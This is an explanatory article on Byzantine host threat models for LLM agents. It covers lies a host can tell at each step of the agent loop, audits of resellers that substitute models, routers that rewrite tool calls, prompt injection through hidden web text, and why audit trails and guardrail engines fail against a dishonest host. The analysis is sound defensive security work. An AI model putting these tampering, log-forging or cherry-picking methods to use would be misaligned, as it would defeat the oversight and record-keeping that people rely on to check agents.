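# Byzantine host models for AI agents: security when the machine running the agent may lie

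## AI agents, hosts and kinds of failure

An AI agent is a program that calls a language model in a loop and acts on what the model returns, for example by reading files, sending messages or placing orders. Its host is the machine that runs its code, together with whoever controls that machine. The host can change what the agent reads, stores and sends. A Byzantine host model assumes that the host may do anything except break standard cryptography. It may, for example, tell different people different things. In many older models of failure, a machine may stop, but it does nothing wrong before it stops. The word "Byzantine" comes from a story in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). Much of the vocabulary comes from the same field, distributed computing, which studies programs that run on several machines and exchange messages.

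A small firm might use an agent to buy office supplies. The firm rents a server from a cloud company, installs the agent there, gives it the password to an account with a supplier, and caps its spending at $100 a day.

### One turn of the loop

The purchasing agent has two main parts, a language model and orchestration code. The language model takes in text and produces text. A model provider runs it on its own machines, and the agent reaches it over the internet. The orchestration code, also called a harness, is an ordinary program on the rented server that does everything else. Suppose the printer paper runs low on a Tuesday when the agent has already spent $38.

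| Step | What happens | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Build the prompt | The orchestration code joins the firm's instructions, the list of tools, the record of the day so far ($38 spent) and the new stock count into one text | Rented server |
| 2. Call the model | The code sends this text to the provider, and the model processes it | Model provider |
| 3. Propose a tool call | The model's output is a structured request: place an order for six reams of paper at $42 | Model provider |
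| 4. Run the tool | The code checks that $38 + $42 = $80 is within the cap, logs in to the supplier's site and places the order | Rented server |
| 5. Store the result | The code adds the supplier's confirmation to the record and raises the day's total to $80 | Rented server |

The code then builds a new prompt that includes the confirmation, and the loop continues until the model returns an ordinary message instead of a tool request. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same sequence in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex sends the whole conversation with every request, so the provider does not need to store earlier requests. If the purchasing agent works the same way, the model has the $38 figure only because the server put it in the prompt. If the server wrote $0 instead, the model would have nothing to compare it with. The address to which Codex sends its requests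 is a setting on the user's side, so anyone who can edit that setting can connect the agent to a different model.

The model cannot observe step 4 independently either. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own", and it receives only a tool's description and result, never the code in between. The model therefore could not distinguish a made-up order confirmation in the right format from a real one. Some tools, including web search and code execution, are an exception because Anthropic runs them on its own servers. If the purchasing agent used such a search tool to look up paper prices, the lookup would happen away from the rented server, but the prompt that led to it would still come from there.

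The spending cap is both a sentence in the instructions, which the model might ignore, and a line of code in step 4, which applies whatever the model returns. *Harnesses & the Agent Loop*, a Florida Atlantic University guide for computer security students, recommends relying on the second kind of control because the harness, not the model, provides an agent's safety properties. This is sound advice against a model that requests the wrong thing, but it does not help against the machine that runs the check, because the instructions and the code are both on the rented server.

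### Who controls the host

The firm itself is the obvious candidate for lying about its agent, since it holds the administrator's password. This matters because other people rely on the agent too. A supplier that ships on credit, for example, might want to know whether an order came from the agent under its cap, or whether an employee entered it by hand and later blamed the software.

The cloud operator has control at a lower level, because a rented server is usually a virtual machine (a share of a physical computer) that runs on top of the operator's own software. On ordinary hardware, that software can read and alter the virtual machine's memory and copy its disk. The firm's administrator password gives it no control over the operator's software.

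The firm might also use an agent-hosting company instead of renting a server. Anthropic sells such a service, called Managed Agents. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, the customer defines the task, the tools and the guardrails, while Anthropic runs the agent and logs every model call, tool call and result. The division in the table then largely disappears, because one company is both the model provider and the host.

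Finally, an intruder may gain administrator rights with a stolen password or through a software flaw. The intruder can then do whatever the legitimate administrator could, possibly without the firm or the cloud operator noticing.

*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) observes that people could host personal agents themselves, but most use third parties for convenience and scale. It also argues that when an agent gets its model and tools from remote services, the orchestration code on the host is often the main point of attack. The paper assumes that the remote services are correct. For the purchasing agent, this means assuming that the provider runs the model it advertises and that the supplier reports its own orders truthfully. Either assumption could fail, but that would be a different problem from a dishonest host.

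### Crash, omission, timing and Byzantine faults

Engineers distinguish a fault from its consequences, though not very consistently. *Fundamentals of Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computing in Asynchronous Environments* (Gärtner, 1999) reports a usage in which a fault is a defect at the lowest level, such as a memory cell that always returns 0. The fault may cause an error, a wrong state of the system, and the error may lead to a failure, a departure from what the system should do. If the defective cell holds the day's spending total, the error is a total that reads $0 at four in the afternoon, and the failure is an order that takes the firm's spending past $100. Many writers use "fault" and "failure" interchangeably when naming the classes below.

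The mildest class is the crash fault, in which the machine works correctly until it halts. If the rented server loses power at 10:05, orders stop, but nothing already in the record is false. However, if the power fails between steps 4 and 5, the supplier has the order and the record does not, so an agent that restarts from the record may buy the paper twice. Lecture notes from UNSW Sydney call a server fail-stop if its clients can tell that it has halted, and fail-silent if they cannot. According to University of Edinburgh course notes, nobody can reliably detect a crash when messages may take any length of time to arrive, because a dead machine and a slow one look alike from outside.

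In an omission fault, the machine fails to send or receive some messages but otherwise keeps running. The server might place the order but lose the supplier's reply. In a timing fault, the response is correct but falls outside the permitted interval. For example, an order due at 23:58 on Tuesday might go out at 00:03 on Wednesday and count against Wednesday's cap.

A machine with a Byzantine fault can behave in any way. It may return a wrong value, such as a total of $8 where the sum is $80, either by accident or because somebody chose the number. It may also equivocate, or make conflicting statements to different parties. The rented server could report $80 of spending to the firm while sending the supplier orders for $400. Each message looks plausible to the party that receives it, and neither party can discover the conflict unless they compare messages.

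These classes are nested. A crash is the omission of every later message, an omission is an infinitely late response, and Byzantine faults include any behaviour at all. A method that tolerates a given number of Byzantine faults therefore tolerates the same number of crashes, but a method designed for crashes may depend on the unchecked assumption that hosts are honest.

In an early version of Anthropic's Managed Agents, according to *Scaling Managed Agents*, all the parts of an agent shared one container (an isolated software environment), and the session was lost whenever the container failed. Anthropic then moved the session log out of the orchestration code. When that code crashes, a fresh copy fetches the log and resumes from the last event. This works well for crashes because a program that merely stops has not written anything false to the log. If the program had been writing false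 entries, the fresh copy would resume from a false record in the same way.

### The Byzantine generals

In the Byzantine generals problem, several divisions of the Byzantine army camp around an enemy city, each under its own general. The generals can communicate only by messenger and must agree whether to attack or retreat, but some of them may be traitors. A traitor can do more damage than a general who falls silent, because he can split the loyal generals by telling one to attack and another to retreat. Lamport and colleagues reduce the problem to a single commander who sends an order to his lieutenants. In any solution, all loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, that order must be the one he sent. Whether a solution exists depends on how many generals are traitors and whether the generals can sign their messages.

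"The Byzantine Generals Problem" was written with reliable computers in mind, and NASA, the Ballistic Missile Defense Systems Command and the Army Research Office paid for part of the work. In such a computer, several processors calculate the same result and take a majority vote. Voting works only if the sound processors start from the same input. A single input comes from a single component, such as a clock or a radar site, which may give different values to different processors. In the paper's story, that component is the commander and the processors are his lieutenants. A solution ensures that the sound processors all use the same value, but it cannot ensure that the value is true, because a broken radar may send the same wrong value to every processor.

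*Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, by Pease, Shostak and Lamport, introduced the Byzantine generals problem without mentioning generals. It also showed that three processors cannot tolerate one faulty one, contrary to general belief. In his note on the 1982 paper, Lamport says he wrote it mainly to give the problem its new name. He had noticed how much attention the dining philosophers problem received because it was told as a story. He first made the generals Albanian, but changed this after a colleague, Jack Goldberg, pointed out that Albanians outside Albania might object.

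The passage most relevant to agents concerns forged signatures. Lamport and colleagues distinguish a processor that malfunctions at random from one guided by a "malicious intelligence", and their example of the latter is a perfectly good processor whose human operator is trying to disrupt the system. The rented server fits this description when it is controlled by an intruder, because no component is defective and the machine does what the intruder wants. But unlike the loyal generals, who can compare messages with each other, the purchasing agent runs on one server and has no second machine to compare anything with.

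### Safety, liveness and the terms of security

A safety property states that some bad thing never happens, and a liveness property states that some good thing eventually does. In Gärtner's example of a road junction, safety means that no two lights show green at once, and liveness means that every waiting car eventually gets a green light. For the purchasing agent, safety includes never spending more than $100 in a day, and liveness includes eventually ordering paper when the stock runs low. An agent that never buys anything satisfies this safety property but violates the liveness property. Someone with a true record of the orders can point to one that broke the spending cap, but paper not arriving by noon doesn't show a liveness violation, because a liveness property sets no deadline. A host can always threaten liveness by switching the agent off, so Grigor and colleagues don't guarantee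 it. Their guarantees cover only the outputs that the host eventually delivers.

A digital signature is data computed from a message with a secret key. Nobody without that key can feasibly produce the signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows which key was used but doesn't guarantee that the message is true. Anyone who has seen a signed message can send it again, so Lamport and colleagues recommend adding sequence numbers. If the firm includes a number in its signed order for six reams, the supplier can recognise a second copy and refuse it.

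A cryptographic hash is a short, fixed-length string that a public function computes from data of any length. In practice nobody can find two different inputs that give the same string, so the hash identifies the data. If the supplier holds the hash of the agent's instructions and someone changes the cap from $100 to $1,000, the hash of the new text will not match.

The trusted computing base of a security claim is the set of parts that must behave correctly for the claim to hold. These parts are called "trusted" because the claim depends on them, whether or not they deserve trust. For the claim that the purchasing agent never exceeds its cap, the base includes the orchestration code, the server's operating system, the cloud operator's software and hardware, and everyone with administrator rights over any of these. It does not include the language model, because the check in step 4 applies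 to whatever the model returns.

A verifier is a party outside the host that decides whether to accept the agent's output. The supplier is a verifier when it decides whether to ship, and the firm's bookkeeper is one when she reads the evening report on her own computer. Grigor and colleagues assume that a verifier follows the checking procedure correctly but may be curious about secrets such as passwords and private prompts, so it can't always be given the complete record. In the arrangement described so far, the supplier and the bookkeeper have little to check, since every order and report reaches them through the rented server.

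## What a Byzantine host is, and recorded cases of hosts that lied

Grigor and colleagues treat the host as "fully malicious but computationally bounded". The host controls the environment the agent runs in. For the purchasing agent, that is the rented server's memory, files, clock and network connections. A fully malicious host may use that control in any way, including behaving perfectly for a year and then lying once. "Computationally bounded" means that the host has a realistic amount of computing power, so it cannot find a secret key by trying every possibility. A firm that trusts its cloud operator can still adopt this definition, because it wants its claims about the agent to hold even if that trust is misplaced.

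A host that can't break cryptography can still misuse any secret stored on it. It can't forge the firm's signature if the firm keeps its signing key elsewhere. But if the purchasing agent signs its own orders with a key on the rented server, the host can use that key to sign any order, and the supplier will find the signature valid. The host can also use the password to the supplier's account if that is stored on the server.

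The host also cannot corrupt parties outside itself. Grigor and colleagues assume that the remote services are correct and do not collude with the host. Suppose the server's administrator has a friend at the supplier who deletes awkward orders from the supplier's records. Those records are then no longer an independent check on the server, and any guarantee that relies on them fails.

The host can switch the agent off, and it also sees every output before the recipient does. Grigor and colleagues allow it to delay or reorder these outputs. A delay hardly matters for an order of printer paper, but a host running a trading agent could read an instruction to buy a thinly traded share, buy some for itself, and release the instruction unaltered a minute later.

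Grigor and colleagues therefore separate two goals. Authentication means that a verifier accepts an output only if it came from a run of the agent as its owner described it. Host-independent autonomy also requires that the host cannot significantly influence the agent's decisions by covert means such as timing or suppression. They claim only authentication for their method and leave autonomy to future work.

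### Lies at each point of the loop

| Point in the loop | Lie | Example with the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Build the prompt | Altered instructions | The host adds a sentence telling the model to prefer a certain shop |
| Build the prompt | False time | On Tuesday afternoon the host sets the clock to Wednesday, which frees another $100 |
| Build the prompt | False randomness | The agent chooses between three equally cheap suppliers at random, and the host picks the number |
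| Call the model | Substituted model | The host sends the prompt to a cheaper model and reports the name of the expensive one |
| Receive the tool call | Altered reply | The model requests six reams from one supplier, and the host changes the supplier |
| Run the tool | Invented result | The host places no order and writes a confirmation anyway |
| Store the result | Restored memory | The host puts back Tuesday morning's record, which shows $0 spent |
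| Send the output | Forged output | An administrator types an order and sends it in the agent's name |
| Send the output | Withheld or cherry-picked output | The host runs the agent many times and forwards only the answer it likes |

A host that can delete the spending cap doesn't need to tamper with the clock. Finer distinctions between kinds of tampering become useful once a defence protects part of the agent. For instance, a processor feature might keep the orchestration code intact while the host still supplies the time and the stored files.

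Several of these lies can achieve the same result. To send business to a favoured shop, the host could rewrite the model's order, or add a sentence to the prompt so that the real model writes the order itself. With the second method, the reply is genuine and comes from the real provider. Grigor and colleagues cite research on steering language models toward arbitrary outputs, and they require an authentic output to come from an actual run of the agent rather than a plausible record assembled afterwards. Checking the model's reply is therefore of little use without also checking the prompt.

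A host can cherry-pick without making a false statement. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can lead to different orders. If the agent picks the favoured shop in one run out of ten, the chance that at least one of *n* independent runs picks it is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or about 88% for 20 runs. The host can forward one of those orders and discard the other runs, and every check on that order will succeed. The supplier could notice only if it knew how many times the agent had run.

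### Resellers and substituted models

The most measurable evidence of lying hosts comes from substituted models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited shadow APIs, which are services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 or Gemini through a route the seller does not disclose. An API is an interface through which one program sends requests to another. Customers use shadow APIs because official access is expensive, hard to pay for or unavailable in their country.

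The team began with papers accepted in 2024 by two research conferences, ICLR and ACL. Of these, 2,113 had public code, and 92 of those projects called language models through an API. Twenty-one of the 92 used at least one shadow API. The team then searched other public code for the same addresses, which led to 17 services and 187 papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. Individuals without a transparent identity ran 15 of the 17 services.

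Substitution takes very little work. Zhang and colleagues included a service in their count when a project's code replaced the official provider's address with another one but kept the official model's name. The address is the same kind of setting that determines where Codex sends its requests. After the change, GPT-5 still appears in the program's requests and records, whichever model responds.

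Zhang and colleagues audited three popular services, testing eight models on each, for a total of 24 endpoints (addresses that accept requests for a particular model). They sent the same questions to the official APIs and averaged three trials. On MedQA, a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own API and about 37% through each of the three resellers. On safety tests, some resold models gave less harmful answers than the official ones, while others had nearly twice the official harmfulness score.

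The team also used fingerprinting, because a wrong answer does not show which model gave it. A program called LLMmap sends carefully chosen questions to an endpoint and compares the replies with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) failed this check, and another three differed substantially from the official model.

These figures are strong evidence that customers often did not get the service they had paid for, but weaker evidence of fraud. Zhang and colleagues use the term "deceptive model claim" only where an endpoint's fingerprint points to a different model from the one on sale, and they state that even this does not establish the operator's intent. Fingerprinting gives probabilities, and an unstable service can perform badly even when it runs the right model. Eleven of the 17 services run on open-source software that supports resale, so a seller might itself have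 bought from a dishonest seller. The results for the 24 endpoints cannot be generalized to the other 14 services, and an endpoint that passed could switch models the next day.

The machines of researchers who used these services sent prompts to an undisclosed route, while the researchers' papers named an official model. Formally, this is the lie in the table. Zhang and colleagues decline to treat the use of shadow APIs alone as misconduct, given the cost of official access and the regional restrictions. Careless configuration is a reasonable explanation for much of it. A reader of such a paper still cannot tell which model did the work, just as the firm's bookkeeper cannot tell from the model's name on a report.

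### Routers and altered tool calls

Many agents reach their model through a router, a service that accepts requests at one address and forwards them to several providers. Routers help manage keys, reduce costs and switch to another provider when one fails. An agent's connection is normally encrypted with transport layer security (TLS), which protects data between the two ends of a connection. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the agent's encrypted connection ends at the router, which opens a new one to the provider. The router therefore holds the prompt, the reply and every tool input and output in readable form. The agent cannot tell whether the reply it receives is exactly what the provider sent.

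Suppose the purchasing agent uses a router, and the model proposes an order for six reams at $42. The router changes the seller to a shop that the router's operator owns. The orchestration code on the rented server checks the amount, finds it within the cap and places the order. The server has worked as designed, and its log accurately records the reply it received. The same kind of tampering could do more damage with a coding agent, because its tools may include commands that run with the developer's own authority.

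*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) reports that Liu and colleagues found malicious routers in use that can manipulate tool calls or steal secrets, which shows that somebody has prepared to carry out such attacks. Careless configuration could explain an address that serves the wrong model, but it is a poor explanation for a router that copies passwords or edits commands. The paper also describes an experiment in which Luo and colleagues showed that the attack works, using an intermediary that rewrote a well-behaved model's response before the agent executed it.

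A reseller or router is an outside party rather than the agent's host, because the orchestration code runs elsewhere. Grigor and colleagues assume that such parties are correct. The cases still matter for hosts, because a host has at least as much power. It handles the prompt before any router does and the reply after, and it can send the agent to a dishonest reseller by changing one setting. A host could plausibly lie to save money too, since a company that sells agents at a fixed price spends less on every request it sends to a cheaper model.

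### Developers who posed as their agents

The recorded cases in which the host lied involve agents that act in public. Some developers have presented an agent as an independent character that posts online or manages money, and people are interested in its statements because no person is supposed to be writing them. Grigor and colleagues report that developers have impersonated their own agents for financial gain, and that others allegedly manipulated an agent's outputs to advertise tokens (tradable crypto assets) or authorise salary payments.

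If the reports are accurate, these incidents were deliberate deceit, because misconfiguration can't explain a person impersonating an agent. However, the evidence is much weaker than in the audit of resellers. Grigor and colleagues cite posts on X for all of these incidents, and one post presents material from an agent's logging system as proof that a developer had written the agent's messages. An agent's log is a file on the developer's machine, which the developer could alter, so it is stronger evidence against the developer than in their favor.

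The platforms that run such agents make this kind of lie easy. Grigor and colleagues compared seven platforms that advertise autonomous agents and found that none made an agent fully independent of its host. On four of the seven, the operator controls execution. Nothing technical stops a developer there from writing the agent's next message, and the public cannot tell that message from the agent's own work.

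### Three threat models that are easy to confuse with this one

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read. A supplier's web page might contain invisible text telling any visiting AI agent to order sixty reams. The model may comply, but the rented server is honest. It enforces the cap in code and accurately logs the page, the model's request and the refusal. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) traces such attacks to a reversal of trust. An agent should rank its developer above its operator, its operator above its user, and all of them above material from its environment, yet most agents treat that material as if it had authority.

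To the model, an instruction from a hostile web page and one inserted by a hostile host are both text in the prompt. If the host is honest, an investigator can use its log to reconstruct a prompt injection, but a Byzantine host could have recorded a harmless web page in the log or attributed the instruction to a page that never contained it.

Byzantine agents are a different problem from Byzantine hosts. One agent in a group sends the others false or contradictory messages, perhaps because an attacker has misled its model, while the machines run everything faithfully. Chu lists such agents among the threats to coordination, separately from prompt injection. One proposed defence, BlockAgents, has the agents reach consensus using a blockchain (a shared record that many machines maintain) and a technique called proof-of-thought, according to the survey *Large Language Model Agent* (2025).

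An agent's peers receive only its messages, so they can't tell an honest agent on a Byzantine host from a Byzantine agent. A defence that tolerates a few lying agents may therefore also tolerate a few lying hosts, if the agents run on separate machines under separate control. If a firm runs all seven of its agents on one rented server, that server controls all seven agents' votes.

An honest-but-curious host follows the program correctly but reads whatever passes through it. The cloud operator might study the firm's purchasing prices but leave every order unchanged. The firm would need to keep secrets from the host but could rely on the agent's results. A Byzantine host can both read and alter, and preventing one does not automatically prevent the other. For example, a supplier's signature on a confirmation exposes any change to it but doesn't hide the price. Grigor and colleagues point out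 that someone who can alter a program can make it reveal its secrets, but being able to read its data doesn't necessarily let someone change what it does.

### Agent security that trusts the host

Most work on agent security concerns a model that somebody has misled, and it relies on the host to keep that model in check. Chu surveyed 116 papers from January 2021 to April 2026 and lists three positions an attacker may hold: an outsider who plants content, a user with limited access, or someone in the supply chain who tampers with models, tools or frameworks before they reach the agent. The list omits the machine running the agent, but a separate table includes an untrusted operator, who could abuse tool permissions and decide what the agent logs.

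Four designs and experiments from 2026 show how this affects particular guarantees. In *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026), the model runs in its own process (a separately running program) without access to files or the network. It can only propose actions to a second process, the engine. The engine checks each proposal against fixed rules, then if necessary with trained classifiers, a second language model and finally a human, and it blocks the action if any check breaks down. Fokou tested this by assuming the model was compromised and sending harmful tool calls straight to the engine. The default configuration blocked 98.9% of 280 attacks, and the strictest one blocked all of them.

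Both processes run on the same host. Fokou assumes that the attacker can't modify the engine's program or run code on the host outside the agent system, and leaves those threats to ordinary infrastructure security. The 98.9% result therefore applies to hostile models on honest machines. An administrator of the rented server could replace the engine with a version that approves everything, and isolating the model wouldn't prevent it.

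The same limit applies to records. *AGENTAO* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes software that allows or denies each tool call, or asks a human to decide, and keeps a structured trail of events. For every call that runs, the trail should contain a permission decision, then a start event, then an end event. An auditor can use this rule to find gaps in an honest machine's records. But a dishonest host can satisfy the rule while writing all three events for an order that never took place, or leaving out all three for one that did. The paper states that the host application is part of the trusted computing base and that the software does not defend against a fully compromised host.

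*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that ties a human's approval to a hash of the exact request, so a changed recipient or amount needs a new approval. The system also stores enough evidence to reconstruct an agent's run later, and in tests on 63 harmless scenarios the reconstruction matched the live record every time. But its trusted parts include the evidence store, the component that delivers approvals and the one that intercepts tool calls. If the host controls all of these, a matching reconstruction shows only that the record is consistent, and a careful forgery would also be consistent.

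AGATE does consider a dishonest insider, a user who gives the agent harmful tasks. The operator's rules restrain that user. With a Byzantine host, the operator may be dishonest, and the people who need protection may be the users or an outside supplier.

Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, studied agents that an attacker has tricked into corrupting their own memory, instructions or settings. Such changes were hard to distinguish from legitimate ones at the operating-system level, but protected backups restored the correct state in every case the team tested. The team assumed that the operating system's core and the backup system were trustworthy, and excluded attackers with direct access to the host. A dishonest host can misuse backups, for example by restoring a morning's record to erase what the agent spent that afternoon.

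Differences in vocabulary can hide these assumptions. Jin and colleagues use "host" to mean the application that contains the agent and has authority over it, so they treat more host control as an advantage. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues call the core of AGATE "host-independent" because it works with three different agent harnesses. Grigor and colleagues use the same term for a result that a verifier can accept without trusting the machine that produced it. A buyer who skims both papers might think they offer the same protection.

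### When it is reasonable to trust the host

It was reasonable for these authors to trust the host. Suppose the firm's owner moves the purchasing agent to a computer in her own office and is the only person who relies on its reports. She has no reason to lie to herself, and no cloud operator controls the machine beneath her software. Fokou's advice to use signed programs, secure deployment and access control is then a sensible way to spend a limited budget. A hostile web page is a more common threat to her than her own computer, and defences that trust the host address that threat directly.

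Protection against a Byzantine host would also have drawbacks for her. Grigor and colleagues tested one method that uses a notary, an outside service that helps to run the agent's encrypted connection and signs a commitment to the exchange. A request to Claude Haiku 4.5 took 1.8 seconds directly and about 2.5 seconds with the notary. By the 32nd message of a conversation, the notarised request took 6.6 seconds, because the record to process kept growing. That delay would hardly matter to an office that buys paper twice a week. The larger drawback is that the owner would have to trust the notary instead of a machine she controls. If someone stole the notary's signing key, the theft would undermine the proofs.

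Her remaining reason to worry about the host is an intruder. Even then, proofs help only if someone checks them on another machine. If she reads the agent's reports on the same office computer, an intruder who can forge a report can also make the checking program show it as valid.

The calculation changes when someone else depends on the agent. A supplier that ships on credit doesn't control the office computer, and the owner's confidence in it doesn't protect the supplier. Renting a server means trusting the cloud operator again, and a customer of an agent-hosting company doesn't control the machine at all. The Byzantine assumption fits these people's position because they couldn't tell if the host lied.

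An owner who runs an agent on her own hardware may still depend on a remote machine for the model. Chen and colleagues count an agent as self-hosted when its code and stored state are on the user's computer, even if the model runs elsewhere. Her computer may run the agent correctly and still send its prompts to a reseller that answers with a different model. She can avoid the reseller by paying the official price for a direct connection, which doesn't require any of the techniques for protecting against dishonest hosts.

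## How Byzantine faults differ from crash faults

Suppose the firm rents a second server, the standby, so that the purchasing agent keeps working if the first fails. After every turn of the loop, the first server saves a checkpoint (a copy of the agent's record from which another machine can resume) in storage that both servers can reach. It also sends the standby a short message every ten seconds to show it is still running. How well this protects the firm depends on how the first server fails.

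### Recovery from a true log and from a false one

On Tuesday the first server places the $42 order, saves a checkpoint that shows $80 spent, and loses power at 10:05. After a minute without messages from it, the standby loads the checkpoint and continues with $20 left under the cap. Nobody needs to verify the checkpoint, because the first server wrote nothing false before it stopped.

Barbara Liskov and Brian Oki made the same assumption in the 1980s when they developed Viewstamped Replication, a method for keeping several copies of a service consistent. In *From Viewstamped Replication to Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, Liskov (2010) recalls that they deliberately left out Byzantine faults because crashes were common at the time and inventing a method for crashes alone was hard enough.

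Now suppose an intruder controls the first server. It keeps sending its message every ten seconds, so the timeout never expires and the standby never takes over. Even honest machines can go wrong without setting off an alarm. In *Agent Mesh*, Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak (2026) studied 147 incidents on a production platform whose agents write and repair software. One agent repeated the same tool call 54 times in eleven minutes. Every call succeeded, so safeguards that counted errors could not react, and the loop ended only when a person stopped the run.

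An attacker can also use timeouts against honest machines. Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, criticise earlier systems that expelled a replica (one of several copies of a service) when it seemed too slow. An attacker could delay honest replicas until the others expelled them, and delaying a replica is generally easier than breaking into it. If the intruder controlled the standby instead of the first server, the standby could take charge just by ignoring the ten-second messages.

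The log also fails, because the intruder can place $400 of orders and save a checkpoint that shows $8 spent. If the firm notices something odd and switches to the standby, the standby's spending check works correctly and allows another $92. The intruder could also restore Tuesday morning's checkpoint, which would give the standby a full $100 to spend.

### Exactly-once execution

Even with an honest log, a crash between placing an order and recording it can lead the agent to buy the paper twice. Exactly-once execution means each action takes effect once, despite crashes and restarts. It matters for purchases but not for steps such as reading the stock count, which do no harm when repeated.

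In 2003 Pleisch and Schiper, in *Fault-Tolerant Mobile Agent Execution*, proposed a way for mobile agents to survive machine crashes. Mobile agents are programs that move from machine to machine to carry out a task, and the ones in this paper did not contain language models. A shopping agent might buy a book on one server, then carry its record of the purchase to a clothing shop's server. If the second server crashes, the agent is stuck and the record may be lost. Pleisch and Schiper therefore send copies of the agent to several machines at each stage of the journey. With several copies, however, one machine may mistake a slow machine for a crashed one and repeat its work, so that the owner pays twice.

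Their system, FATOMAS, makes the copies agree on one result before the agent moves on:

1. The first machine on the list runs the agent's task as a tentative transaction, which it can still cancel.
2. If the other machines suspect that it has crashed, the next one on the list runs the task as well.
3. The copies agree on whose run counts, on the agent's new state, and on the machines for the next stage.
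4. The chosen machine makes its transaction permanent. Any other machine that ran the task cancels its own.
5. The agent moves on in its new state. A machine that crashed learns the decision when it recovers, and then keeps or cancels its work.

A majority of the machines at each stage must stay up while the copies reach agreement, and crashed machines must eventually recover so that they can cancel leftover work. In tests on seven computers, an agent with three copies per stage took three to four times as long as a single agent. When the first machine on the list crashed, most of the extra delay came from the ten-second timeout. A shorter timeout would have sped up recovery but increased the risk of mistaking a slow machine for a crashed one.

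Pleisch and Schiper leave out Byzantine faults, and a lying machine could break their procedure. In step 3, the copies choose a result that one machine proposed, without repeating its work. That machine could propose an agent state with the book missing, and the honest machines would forward it. In step 4, a machine that should cancel its transaction could make it permanent instead. The copies would still have reached agreement, but the agent's record would be wrong or its owner would be billed twice.

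The service can also prevent duplicates by recognising repeated requests. The agent attaches an identifier to each request, and if the service has already processed that identifier, it returns the earlier confirmation. According to Pleisch and Schiper, different copies of an agent can generally produce the same identifiers only if the agent is deterministic, meaning that the same state and input always lead to the same steps. An agent that uses a language model usually isn't. It might order six reams from one shop before a crash and five from another after the restart, and each shop would treat its order as new.

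### Why replay doesn't restore an agent's behaviour

Ordinary business software often handles crashes through durable execution. The system logs a program's external effects, and after a crash it reruns the program against the log to the point where it stopped. Developers attach an identifier to each action that must not happen twice. Shaikh and colleagues explain that this works less well for agents because it requires a program that behaves the same way when rerun and a developer who knows the actions in advance. An agent chooses its actions while it runs, so the developer has no place in the code to attach the identifier.

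Shaikh and colleagues conclude that replay "recovers position but not behaviour". A restarted purchasing agent can recover the conversation, the $80 total and its place in the loop. It can also reuse the model's earlier replies if the log contains them. But the next reply is newly generated and may differ from what the model would have produced without the crash.

One reported incident shows how earlier attempts can interfere with later ones. A service kept its event log outside the area that the platform cleaned between attempts, and 21 events built up over six runs. A test that expected exactly one event found three, some of them left over from previous runs. The service's code was correct, and no fix to it could have made the test pass.

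The platform now labels each test result with hashes of the files, the computing environment and the test. If two results with the same label disagree, it sets the evidence aside instead of retrying. The study covers one platform, and the team that built it also diagnosed its failures. The team has specified but not built a ledger for recognising repeated effects, so whether it would work is unknown.

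All of these machines were honest, but a Byzantine host can use the same unpredictability as an excuse. If the firm replays Tuesday's prompt and gets a different order, the difference doesn't prove that the host lied about the original. The host could also use deliberate crashes to disguise cherry-picking, because each new run would look like a normal recovery.

### Why crashes need 2f + 1 replicas and lies need 3f + 1

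Let *n* be the number of replicas and *f* the largest number that may be faulty at once. A faulty replica may never answer, so a group that insists on more than *n* − *f* answers may wait forever. A quorum is the number of replicas whose agreement makes a decision count, and also any group of that size. It can therefore have at most *n* − *f* members. Two such groups have 2(*n* − *f*) members between them, counting shared members twice. As only *n* replicas exist, the groups must share at least

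2(*n* − *f*) − *n* = *n* − 2*f* members.

Shared members carry knowledge from one decision to the next. If one quorum approves the paper order and another later considers an order for toner, somebody in the second quorum has to know about the paper. How many members the quorums must share depends on the kind of fault:

- Under crash faults, any replica that answers is truthful, so one shared member is enough. This requires *n* − 2*f* ≥ 1, or *n* ≥ 2*f* + 1.
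- Under Byzantine faults, *f* of the shared members may lie, so the quorums must share at least *f* + 1. This requires *n* − 2*f* ≥ *f* + 1, or *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1.

Tolerating one faulty replica takes at least three replicas if it can only crash and four if it can lie. In a system with three replicas, A, B and C, and quorums of two, each replica has recorded $38 of spending, and an intruder controls C. A and C approve the $42 paper order, but the message to B is late. Then a $50 toner order arrives, and B and C respond. B calculates $38 + $50 = $88 and approves. C has already approved the paper order but approves the toner too, and the day's total reaches $130. If C had crashed instead of approving the toner, B would have had to wait for A, and A would have refused the order.

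With a fourth replica, D, the quorum rises to three. A, B and C approve the paper order while D misses it. Any three replicas that consider the toner order will include A or B, which are both honest. If B, C and D respond, B can show D the signed votes for the paper order, and the signatures prove that B didn't invent them. D then rejects the toner order, so C can't get a quorum.

Liskov explains the crash minimum slightly differently. The *f* replicas that didn't answer may be slow rather than crashed, and *f* of those that did answer may crash afterwards, so at least *f* + 1 must process each request, for a total of 2*f* + 1 replicas. For Byzantine faults, Castro and Liskov reason that the replicas that didn't answer may all be honest while *f* of the *n* − *f* that answered are lying. The honest answers must still outnumber the false ones, so *n* − 2*f* must be greater than *f*, which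 again means *n* must be at least 3*f* + 1.

These counts assume that replicas fail independently. Castro and Liskov recommend giving each replica a different administrator, a different root password and a different implementation of the software. Four virtual machines from a single cloud operator count as separate replicas if a power supply fails, but a dishonest operator controls all four votes.

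### Agreeing on a decision and voting on an answer

Castro and Liskov's method, known as PBFT, uses 3*f* + 1 replicas to process requests in a single agreed order. One replica, the primary, proposes the order:

1. A client sends its request to the primary.
2. The primary gives the request a number and sends this proposal to the other replicas.
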